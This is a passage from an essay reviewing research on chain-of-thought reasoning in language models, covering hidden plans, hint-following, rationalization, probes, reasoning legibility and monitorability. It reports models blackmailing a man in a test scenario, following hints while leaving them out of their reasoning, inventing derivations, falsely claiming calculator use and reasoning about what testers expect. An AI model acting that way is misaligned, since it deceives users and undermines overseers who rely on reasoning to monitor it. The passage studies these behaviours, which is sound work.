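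The text was clearly enough for a different network to continue the reasoning. But QwQ-32B could have solved these problems from scratch, so its success doesn't show that it followed the small model's plan. The small model gained almost nothing from the better start, which suggests that the results depended mostly on what each network computed for itself.

### Which written steps matter

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, gave a score to each step. They slightly changed the numbers in it, asked for an answer straight away, and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer moved:

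score = ½ (|p₁ − p₂| + |p₃ − p₄|).

With all the earlier steps intact, p₁ is the probability when the step is intact and p₂ is the probability when it is altered. The other two probabilities make the same comparison with the earlier steps altered too. The second comparison matters because a step may seem useless only because other steps contain the same information. On competition-style maths problems, more than 30% of the steps from Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those from Qwen3.6-35B. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps mostly preserved the accuracy of another large model.

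They could also control whether a model used a step without changing its words. They took the average difference between the hidden states at high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and added it to the hidden states at a step containing an error. This could make the model follow an error it would otherwise have ignored, and subtracting the difference could have the opposite effect. So the hidden states partly determine whether the model uses a written step.

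The score measures only a step's effect on an immediate answer, so it can miss the effect on later reasoning. In the multiplication, "28 = 20 + 8" may do little for an immediate answer but determine everything the model writes next. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found this difference in *Thought Anchors* when they compared two methods on 20 solutions to hard maths problems. Calculations had the largest effect when the model had to answer immediately after each sentence, but sentences that made a plan or went back on an earlier step did when it could continue reasoning.

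For the second method, they had the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. The sentence's importance was

D(p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | original sentence)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They counted only replacements whose meaning was clearly different. Without "347 × 8 = 2776", a model that had already split 28 into 20 and 8 would probably do the same calculation again. Without the split, it might take another route.

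This method isolates the effect of the sampled tokens fairly well. All the replacements start from the same text, and therefore the same hidden states, so only the sampled tokens can make the results differ. The importance of planning sentences is good evidence that writing down a plan can settle something the hidden states had not yet determined.

But some written plans are hard to remove. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a test scenario in which models blackmail a man over an affair. They resampled a sentence until its content stopped recurring. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the decision. Planning statements took more attempts to remove, and removing them changed the decision more. The hidden states may already have contained the plan, or the scenario may have prompted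 the same idea afresh each time. Resampling alone can't distinguish these explanations.

Macar and colleagues also found that a sentence has more effect if the model could have written it at that point. Neither handwritten expressions of doubt or moral concern nor sentences from other models changed the rate of blackmail much. Similar sentences that the model produced in context reduced it much more, in some cases to zero. Models may therefore recover easily from inserted mistakes partly because the mistakes are unlike what they would have written.

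Written reasoning can influence a model's answer even when none of its sentences states the reason for that answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model questions with a hint at a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied this reasoning, one sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint. The more of it they copied, the more often the model chose the wrong answer.

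### Planning with and without writing

Written reasoning doesn't improve all parts of planning equally. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 planning questions, with and without written reasoning. A statistical model with two separate abilities explained the results best. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

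σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where the θs are a model's abilities, the bs are the difficulties of the question, and σ converts a number into a probability. Because the two parts are multiplied, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other.

The first ability covers questions such as which actions are possible now and what state an action leads to. The second covers questions about the whole range of possible states, such as whether a given situation could ever arise. Written reasoning raised the first by 1.81 on this scale but lowered the second by 0.39. Larger models also improved mainly on the first.

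Another experiment also separated the effect of added text's content from that of its length. For questions about which situations could arise, Huang and colleagues put a complete list of the reachable states in the prompt. Accuracy for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a false list lowered accuracy by about 23 points. The model could use such a list but was poor at producing one, and its score fell to 35.4% when it had to write a program to generate the list.

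They also trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. This suggests that hidden states often contain relevant information that doesn't reach the answer, though probes alone can't show whether the models use it.

### How a character can steer the network

If written words change what the network computes next, a character can influence the network through what it writes. janus has described stories by base models in which a character introduces a magic book, declares that whatever is written in it will shape the rest of the story, and then writes in it. The network continues from text that now includes those words, and the story tends to follow them.

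The network produced the sentence in the book, so no separate being intervened. But the network had not fixed every word before the program sampled it, and the words then affected its later hidden states. A paragraph from Wikipedia would affect them too, but the book is more interesting because the story changes in the direction the character wanted. That change depends on how the network predicts such stories will go, so the same book might do nothing in a story about a fraudulent wizard.

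An assistant's doubts can work similarly. After writing "wait", a reasoning model is more likely to check its previous step. Doubts that arise in context can also keep a model from committing blackmail. An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that training can produce this kind of influence too. One interpretation of their result is that Claude steers text outside the Assistant's turn towards outcomes the Assistant would prefer.

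These cases support the claim that written plans can belong to the character, since the character's aims help predict what follows. They also cast some doubt on the claim that hidden plans belong only to the network. If the character writes what it intends to do and the network then prepares the words that carry it out, that hidden preparation serves the character's plan.

### Whether the two can vary separately

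Researchers can change hidden states without changing the text the network has read. Brauer and colleagues did this at the dots, Zhao and colleagues at written steps, and Lindsey and colleagues at the line break in the carrot couplet. The output changed in each case, which gives hidden states some of the independence from the text that the proposal needs.

Researchers cannot change the text without also changing the hidden states that later positions read. The persistence of planning statements suggests that a hidden plan might still survive the loss of a particular sentence, but Macar and colleagues did not look for one in the hidden states. A better test would make the written and hidden plans conflict. Researchers could leave "28 = 20 + 8" in the text, steer the hidden states towards 30 − 2, and see which products the model wrote next.

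Even if the hidden plan determined the answer when it conflicted with the written one, the two could be separated only by intervening on the model. When a model reasons normally, they depend on each other at every step. The network computes 2776 in its hidden states, writes it, and reads it back into its hidden states for the addition. If every plan belonged to either the network or the Assistant, this calculation would have to pass from the network to the Assistant and back, which adds nothing to the explanation of how the model reached 9716.

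## Conclusions reached before the reasoning is written

When a model multiplies 347 by 28 in writing, it writes 2776 first and then uses it to reach 9716. A model can also reach an answer first and then write steps chosen to lead to it.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues traced three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the square root of 0.64, their graph showed the network taking the square root of 64, which matched the step it wrote.

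The model can't calculate the cosine of 23423 directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The graph showed no calculation, so the model's answer was probably a guess, and possibly an educated one, since the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1.

The third calculation used the same cosine, but this time the user claimed to have worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4. The model had to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5. The influence ran as follows:

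1. Features for the user's "4" and for the coming multiplication by 5 became active.
2. Together they activated features for 4 divided by 5, which is 0.8.
3. Those activated features that promote the digit 8, and the model gave 0.8 as the cosine.
4. It then multiplied 0.8 by 5 and got 4.

The cosine is actually about 0.755. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the reasoning ended at the new number. In the square-root problem, changing the suggestion did not change the result, although the written reasoning sometimes included second-guessing.

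This is a hidden plan by the definition used so far, because a representation of the later answer shaped an earlier number, much as a planned rhyme shapes the line before it. Unlike the line of verse, though, this text is written as an explanation. It gives 0.8 as the reason for 4, although the model wrote 0.8 in order to arrive at 4.

Lindsey and colleagues couldn't explain why the model took up the user's answer, because their method doesn't trace what directs attention. They also had a clear guess about what they would find in these problems. The trace therefore shows that models can reason backwards, but not how often they do.

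### How often models mention a hint

Researchers estimate how often this happens by asking multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a wrong answer. They pick out the cases in which the model switches to that answer and check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using suggestions from a supposed expert and misleading patterns in the position of the right answers. The models followed these cues but did not mention them in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer.

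Young ran similar tests on 12 open models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. A judge model classified the reasoning as openly depending on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Young also searched the reasoning and the reply to the user for words connected with the hint, such as "professor". The table gives the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Openly depends on the hint | Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the reply |
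|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is almost twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit and the judge probably more lenient, and the model itself may have changed. Classifying the same 10,276 cases differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The absolute rates therefore mean little, but the rates differ widely between hints. The reasoning openly depended on the hint 79.4% of the time when it came from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when the hint was that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation.

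Most of these models mentioned the hint in their reasoning but left it out of the reply. In a second analysis of such cases, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found that 11.8% mentioned the hint in neither place. The proposal handles cases where the hint appears only in the reasoning fairly well. If a model defers to the professor in its reasoning but gives only a chemistry argument in its reply, the reply is the rationalization, and the character's plan is in the written reasoning, as the proposal predicts.

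Reasoning can mention a hint without stating a decision to follow it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) counts only reasoning that states a decision to tailor the answer to somebody's preference. All 15 models tested produced such statements more often when the preference was explicit than when it was implied, and more often when it came from the user than from a tool's output.

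Training can also teach a model to use a hint without mentioning it. In an arithmetic experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), 75% of the hints were correct, so following them usually gave the right answer. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more and more often but rarely mentioned them. Four modified training methods made it mention them much more often.

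### Hints that take work to follow

A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is B" without writing anything about it. This is harder when the hint is a calculation whose result gives the letter. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues found that Gemini models followed such complex hints much less often than simple ones, and that when they did, they often wrote out the calculation. Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the test on 11 models in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), using science questions that each model could usually answer correctly.

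The experiment measured how much more often a model chose the hinted answer without disclosing the hint than it chose that answer when given no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and was close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints too, but almost always disclosed doing so. The experiment can't show whether the other models were unable to work out the complex hints or just less willing to use them once they had to reason about them.

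Models often wrote out the calculation even when they could have done it silently. The rate at which they followed a complex hint without disclosing it did not exceed 30% for any combination of model and hint type. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that writing out the calculation is a habit from training, in which case further training could remove it.

One model, OLMo-3, was also tested at successive stages of its training. After training on example solutions, it followed simple hints most often but was also most open about doing so. It would often work out the right answer, note that the planted answer key disagreed, and write that it was deferring to the key. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between pairs of responses, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct a derivation of the hinted answer and present it as its own. Later reinforcement learning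 didn't make it noticeably more open. These results come from one model family, and other developers' training may have different effects.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

If a model settles on its answer early, its hidden states should contain that answer before the text does. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using five small models and yes-or-no questions. They averaged the hidden states from just before the reasoning began, separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and took the difference between the two averages, as Maar and colleagues did for rhymes. They then scored new questions by how closely their hidden states pointed in the direction of this difference. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5.

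The AUC was at least 0.988 for every model on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. It ranged from 0.808 to 0.961 on judging whether sentences about sport were plausible, and from 0.688 to 0.878 on logical deduction. Written reasoning helped most on deduction. For example, it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on that task, but by only 0.4 percentage points on anachronisms.

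Cox and colleagues then added or subtracted multiples of this difference while the model wrote. This often reversed a correct answer. In its reasoning, the model sometimes invented a premise. For example, when steered towards "yes" on a sentence about Lionel Messi, one model wrote that he is a basketball player. At other times, the premises stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed from them.

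These results suggest that the early state fixes the answer and the reasoning is then written to fit it, but each result has another explanation. An invented premise, once written, might itself lead the model to the wrong answer. The non sequiturs might arise because the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its answer, which could push it directly towards "yes". Steering during the reasoning but not the answer would help to separate these possibilities. Random changes of the same size also reversed many answers in the smaller models, though fewer than the targeted ones did. In the one reasoning model tested, steering rarely changed the answer.

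In a related experiment, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes on three models to predict, before the model wrote any reasoning, whether a hint would change its answer. They excluded cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint. The probes' AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82. At distinguishing answers changed by a hint from answers that merely agreed with it, these early probes did about as well as a GPT-5-nano monitor that read the finished reasoning. Probes at the end of the reasoning did better than the monitor.

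That may not show that the model had already decided to follow the hint. A model unsure of its answer is probably easier to sway, so a probe could make the same prediction by detecting that uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which information their probes rely on and whether the model uses it.

They also tested whether a probe could tell which answer the hint had suggested. In one layer of Qwen-3-8B, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, and then rose to 95% near the end. The model didn't need to keep the hint in its hidden state at every step, because attention could retrieve it from the cache when the model answered.

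### Easy and hard questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) followed two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, throughout their reasoning. At each point, it compared a probe's prediction of the final answer, the answer the model gave if made to stop there, and the judgement of another model that read only the text so far.

On MMLU, a test mostly of recalled knowledge, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the beginning, while the reader became accurate only later in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started much lower and improved gradually. The researchers measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose. A value near zero means the two rose at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.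 The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, with values of 0.435 and 0.227.

In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. In one of these, a response to a question about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change.

Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, which may be too harsh, because being able to answer is different from having finished thinking. A student who is almost sure of an answer may still check the other options, and the check is genuine if finding a mistake would change the answer. A probe that stays at 90% shows that no such mistake turned up, but it doesn't show that the model would have ignored one.

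In other responses, the model's answer really did change during the reasoning. On a question about Python, the reasoning was moving toward an answer that would have been right in Python 2. When the text acknowledged that the question was about Python 3, the text and the probe switched together. Expressions of doubt and sudden realizations were about twice as common per step in responses where the probe's confidence wasn't high from start to finish. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, written reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe, while for GPT-OSS they tended to come before them. These patterns also depended on how the researchers defined a shift, so they don't settle whether the text or the hidden state changes first.

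### Knowing the answer without knowing the route

A model that reaches an answer early has not necessarily planned the reasoning that follows. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 12 tasks to predict the final answer, the length of the reasoning and the next few tokens. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on the tasks to make planning as likely as possible.

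One task was to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The whole sequence was in the prompt, so the answer could in principle be computed before any reasoning was written. But the probe was right only 51% of the time, about chance, after the smaller model had counted all but the last digit in writing, and 97% of the time once it had counted the last one. On a task of finding paths between points, the probe could likewise read the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

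Questions about common sense and general knowledge produced an early signal, as in the other studies. This signal was usually less accurate than the answer the model gave when asked to reply without reasoning, so Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret it as a rough impression rather than the result of silently working through the steps.

The probes predicted even less of the reasoning that followed. The smaller model's next two tokens were among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time, but accuracy declined for later tokens, except on tasks with very regular solutions. On most tasks, early states were also poor predictors of how long the reasoning would be. They did well on tasks such as counting digits, where the length of the reasoning followed the length of the input.

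These findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. On an easy question, the network may have the answer before it writes, but it still seems to compose the explanation a little at a time. On a hard question, it usually has neither the answer nor the explanation in advance. None of these experiments found a long, detailed plan hidden behind unrelated text, but probes can miss information stored in a form they can't detect, and stronger models may plan further ahead.

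### A "No" after a "Yes"

Occasionally the answer contradicts the reasoning. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. In its reasoning, the model checked the sum and confirmed that it was correct. It then began its reply with "No" and called the equation incorrect, but in the next line it apologized and confirmed the equation.

The model seems to have a strong tendency to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the network has contradictory beliefs about the Assistant. It expects the Assistant to be knowledgeable, but also to say "No" to questions like this, perhaps because they look like trick questions. They compare the network to an actor given inconsistent stage directions, who may perform unconvincingly while trying to play the part.

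This case supports the proposal insofar as the written reasoning, which points to "Yes", is easy to tell apart from the hidden process that produces "No". But if the explanation is right, the "No" comes from the network's representation of what the Assistant would say, so attributing it to the network alone would leave out the part that explains it. The explanation is only a guess, though, and training might instead have produced a habit of writing "No" after such questions that involves no representation of the Assistant.

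### Keeping only the reasoning that matters

The cosine calculation is a harder case for the proposal. The written plan is to find the cosine and multiply it by 5, but the plan that determined the result was to start from 4 and find a number that would lead to it. If every plan in the written reasoning belongs to the character, the proposal attributes the written plan to the Assistant and the one that determined the result to the network.

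A defender could repair the proposal by counting a written step as part of the Assistant's planning only if changing that step would change the answer. The Assistant would still be responsible for the words of a rationalization, as people are for their excuses, but those words would not count as its plan.

Some evidence makes this repair attractive. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, inserted an error into one step, cut off the rest and let the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K (the school word problems), 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). The model's normal accuracy fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%. On one set of multi-step arithmetic problems, altered numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of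 the time. The repaired proposal would therefore attribute most of the reasoning on hard problems to the character, and those are also the problems where the answer is hardest to read in advance.

But a step can be useful even if altering it wouldn't change the answer. Written steps more than doubled the GSM8K score of the largest model Kurtulush tested, yet on the same kind of problem Gemma nearly always reached the right answer despite an altered step. It could presumably recover the right number from the question or from earlier steps. Jia and Mu found that errors spread much less in a model trained for reasoning, which corrected itself more often. Under the repair, less of the reasoning would count as the Assistant's own if it checked its work than if it were careless, which can't be right.

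A better test would measure whether the written steps contributed to the answer, not whether one damaged step would ruin it. Even then, whether a step counted as the Assistant's would depend on what the network could do without writing. Dhoot and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 got considerably more multi-digit multiplications right when it could write, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained little. The same written multiplication might then be part of the Assistant's plan in GPT-5.5 but contribute nothing in Claude Opus 4.8. This is a reasonable way to describe what caused the answer, but it is a strange basis for separating the Assistant's mind from the network that produces it.

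The repair also doesn't show who owns the hidden plan. People rationalize too. A manager who dislikes an applicant may reject her and cite a gap in her CV, sincerely believing that the gap was the reason. Only his dislike caused the rejection, but the decision is still his, and we don't attribute it to a second agent inside him. In the same way, an Assistant might have reached 0.8 because it wanted to agree with the user, whatever it wrote about cosines.

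This reply shows that a false explanation doesn't require a second owner, but not that the Assistant is the owner. We already know that the manager both had the dislike and gave the excuse, but whether the same is true of the Assistant is in dispute. The network might work backwards from 4 because the Assistant wishes to please, or because it has a routine for making any worked solution come out at the number given in the prompt. Researchers could test this by giving the same sum and the same suggested 4 to a character who wants to catch the user out. If the network still worked backwards to 0.8, the wish to please would be a poor explanation.

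## Whose voice the written reasoning is in

A written plan isn't always the character's, because people also write plans about characters. The claim that written plans belong to the character therefore depends on who seems to be writing, and a base model can write as almost anyone.

### Three kinds of written plan

Suppose a base model continues the story of David, Linda and the lukewarm reference. It could put a plan into the text in at least three ways:

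- *An inner monologue.* "I'll write her the letter, David thought, but I won't mention the Henderson deal."
- *A narrator's comment.* "David had already decided that the letter would be friendly and no help at all."
- *An author's outline.* "Chapter 3: David writes a weak reference. Keep him likeable, so readers are shocked when Linda finds out in chapter 5."

The monologue is David's plan in his own words. The comment reports the same plan in the words of a narrator, who may know things David doesn't. The outline is a plan about David, and it goes against what he wants, since he hopes Linda will never find out.

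Each of the three lines makes a lukewarm letter more likely, and changing it would probably change the letter. So a written plan can shape the text that follows even if it isn't the character's plan.

A defender could reply that the outline belongs to a different character, the author. Marks and colleagues say that a model writing this story has to represent an implicit author as well as David and Linda. But nearly every written plan implies some writer, so this reading makes the claim almost trivial, and we could no longer use it to conclude that a plan in the Assistant's reasoning is the Assistant's.

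Researchers who study role-play already treat these kinds of text differently. *Guess What I am Thinking* (2025) presents a benchmark in which models supply a character's missing thoughts in a scene. One set of reference answers contains the thoughts the novelist gave the character, and another contains analyses by literary experts and fans.

Developers can also train role-playing models on either the character's thinking or an author's notes. A prompt in *CogDual* (2025) asks for the character's own thinking before an action, though it tells the model to write as a psychology expert. The model starts with the character's first judgement of the situation, then covers other people's intentions and the character's feelings and strategy. A template in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (2025) is closer to an author's notes, because the model drafts the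 character's reply several times and works out between drafts what a great response needs. The prompt also supplies the finished reply, so the "thought process" is a reconstruction. Models trained in these two ways could give the same reply, whether they worked through the character's thoughts or planned the reply as an author would.

### Two readings of a reasoning model's text

Marks and colleagues leave open whether a reasoning model treats its reasoning text as the Assistant's thoughts or as a computation that helps it simulate the Assistant.

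If the written reasoning represents the Assistant's thoughts, it should stay readable, because the Assistant is a human-like character and such characters think in ordinary language. If it is only a computation, nothing about the character would stop reinforcement learning from making it unreadable.

But readable reasoning is weak evidence for the first reading, since an author's outline is readable too. Unreadable reasoning isn't decisive against it, because people write notes that nobody else can follow, and a network might be producing the Assistant's thoughts badly. The strongest evidence against the first reading would be text that no human-like character would write but that the model needed in order to answer well.

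An experiment by Marks and colleagues fits the first reading fairly well. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and began its reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", wrote a plan to leave paperclips out of its answer, and then gave a harmless reply. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded this goal, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. They think the network was choosing a plausible secret for an AI character to have.

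So the network can treat reasoning text as a character's private thoughts. But the researchers wrote the opening in the first person and included a secret to hide, so the result doesn't show whose thoughts the model writes when it begins the reasoning itself.

### The Assistant, or somebody planning for it

People who read a lot of reasoning text often find that Claude's sounds like the Assistant thinking something over, while text from OpenAI's models sounds more like a separate author who applies criteria to decide what the Assistant should say and has no stake in the result.

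Suppose a user wants to read his girlfriend's messages without her knowing. In the first voice, the reasoning might be, "I don't want to help with this, because she hasn't agreed to it. He sounds miserable, though, and I can talk to him about that." In the second, it might be, "The request involves accessing another person's messages. The assistant should refuse and offer support." Both could lead to the same reply.

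OpenAI has released some reasoning from a version of its o3 model before safety training, and part of it closely fits the second description. The model is responding to a question about whether it is being tested. It writes about what ChatGPT typically says to such questions and what the test's designers might expect, then picks its answer accordingly. This is much how a scriptwriter might discuss a familiar character. The use of the name "ChatGPT" is weak evidence by itself, because the model's instructions identify it as ChatGPT. OpenAI also released only a few of these texts.

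OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use markers to put their reasoning in an "analysis" channel and their answer in a "final" one, as the programmer Armin Ronacher explains. Separate channels give training a simple way to teach two styles. They also make it easy to imagine two writers, but they don't imply that there are two.

Often the reasoning doesn't sound like anyone in particular. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) quotes DeepSeek-R1 rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". It rejects one version with "We should avoid adding new ideas", and later writes, "So let's use 'hurled'." This could be the voice of the Assistant or of an editor preparing the Assistant's answer. The two voices would also be hard to tell apart on most maths problems. They should differ mainly when the answer depends on what the Assistant values.

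When Anthropic announced visible extended thinking, it warned users that Claude's reasoning was "more detached and less personal-sounding" than its normal replies, because the company had not applied its usual character training to the reasoning. Claude's reasoning could still sound more personal than o3's, and later versions may have changed. But the difference between the two companies' models remains an impression that readers formed from texts they chose, usually knowing the source.

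The difference could matter for safety. If a model refuses a harmful request after reasoning that it doesn't want anyone to get hurt, training that rewards the refusal may strengthen that motive. If the model instead reasons that the Assistant is supposed to refuse, the same reward may strengthen its ability to predict what developers want. Some people conclude that a character who speaks in both the reasoning and the answer would be more robust in unfamiliar situations.

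Some OpenAI staff reportedly see no need for a shared voice, because their models' characters are fairly robust without one. Claude's character seems more robust still, which could count in favor of a shared voice, but this is also an impression, and Anthropic may just be better at training characters. The argument that rewards strengthen the stated motive is plausible, but it assumes that this motive produced the refusal. If the refusal was already determined before the network wrote any reasoning, the reward might strengthen something else.

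The surest way to make reasoning sound like the Assistant is to train on the reasoning text, but a model trained this way might learn to write appealing thoughts regardless of what determines its answer. People who monitor the reasoning would then learn less from it.

### The dispute over illegible reasoning

On hard science questions, o3's reasoning can contain strings of words such as "illusions", "overshadow" and "vantage" that make no apparent sense in context. Claude's reasoning is mostly ordinary English. Researchers disagree about whether training on the reasoning text explains the difference.

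On one view, reinforcement learning on final answers makes words drift from their usual meanings unless developers prevent it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason by reinforcement learning without first training it on worked examples, and its reasoning mixed languages and was often hard to read. DeepSeek added readable examples and a reward for consistent language when it trained R1. More recently, Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5.

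On this view, Claude's reasoning is readable because training has shaped it, at least by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported accidentally exposing about 8% of reasoning texts to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

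Sceptics reply that o3 is the exception. Reasoning from Gemini, Qwen, Kimi and many other models is much closer to ordinary English, and several of these models are more capable than o3. The sceptics think that legibility depends on details such as the text a model starts from, and that the pressure for good answers has no strong effect on it either way. Badly configured servers may also have produced some of the garbled text collected from R1.

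The o3 texts from before safety training partly support both views. They already use some words in peculiar ways, as expected under the first view. But the long, repetitive loops are much rarer in them and seem to have become common only after safety training that included examples of reasoning, so in this case training on the reasoning text apparently made it less readable.

The first view is hard to test with models whose training is secret. If strange reasoning is taken as the natural result and readable reasoning as a sign of hidden pressure, no model can provide evidence against the view. Developers could settle much of this by training two copies of one model on the same problems and putting pressure on the reasoning text of only one.

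Even if training explains why Claude's reasoning sounds like the Assistant, the reasoning may still be the Assistant's. Training also shaped the Assistant's answers, and people don't conclude from this that the answers are someone else's. The voice would be misleading if the written reasoning no longer influenced the answer, and a reader can't tell from the style alone whether it does.

### Several voices in one text

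Kim and colleagues argue that the written reasoning of reasoning models contains more than one voice. They call this a "society of thought", in which different perspectives question and correct one another. They collected reasoning on 8,262 problems and used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for signs of conversation. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to pose and answer questions than that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, and about 21 points more likely to shift perspective.

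The judge then divided each text among its apparent speakers. It found seven speakers in R1's work on the sentence about hatred, including one who proposed bold alternatives and another who objected to any change of meaning. It found one in V3's work on the same task.

To check the judge, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 human debates. The judge's counts of speakers closely tracked the real numbers, and it assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker in debates between two people and 69% in debates among four. But every debate had at least two participants, so the test couldn't show whether the judge would also find several speakers in the notes of one person arguing with herself.

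They also changed the hidden states of a smaller model trained on R1's output while it solved arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Strengthening a feature associated with surprise, which is active on words like "Oh!" in conversations, raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the text contained more disagreement and checking. Strengthening random features linked to conversation also helped, but much less.

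This is good evidence that a back-and-forth style helps a model reason. In a separate experiment, small base models became more conversational when training rewarded only correct answers and the right format. The findings are much weaker evidence that the reasoning contains several characters. The surprise feature may work mainly by making the model check its last step, as the word "wait" does. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a model simulates a group or a single mind that imagines a group.

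In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues looked for shifting voices in a model's hidden states. They defined eight "personas", such as a planner, an explorer and a verifier, based on the stages of solving a problem. They used prompts to push responses towards or away from each role, and from those responses derived a direction in the hidden states for each persona. They could then track how active each direction was as the model reasoned.

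If these directions track the voice in the text, the most active one in each paragraph should match the persona a reader would assign to that paragraph. Herrmann and colleagues had another model label each paragraph with a persona, ranked the eight directions by activity, and averaged 1/r, where r is the rank of the labelled persona's direction. A perfect match gives 1, and random ranking gives 0.34. They compared this score with the one from always ranking the personas by how common their labels were. They also tested strengthening or weakening selected directions in particular paragraphs.

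| Model | Match, ranking by common labels | Match, ranking by hidden states | Accuracy before steering | Accuracy after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.35 | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.49 | 0.54 | 53.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.51 | 0.47 | 44.4% | 48.8% |

The hidden states beat the simple ranking in only two of the four models, and only narrowly. The directions helped predict whether an answer would be correct, but random directions did about as well. Herrmann and colleagues say that their "polylogue" doesn't imply separate agents or voices.

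Their personas are also jobs more than people. One person can plan, explore and check while solving a single problem, and we would still call the plan hers. To show that a text contains several characters, researchers would need to find speakers who want different things or lack each other's knowledge. The proposal would then need a way to decide which speaker owned the plan that emerged from their argument. If the voices are only stages of one character's thinking, they pose no problem for the proposal.

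### The model behind a character's choices

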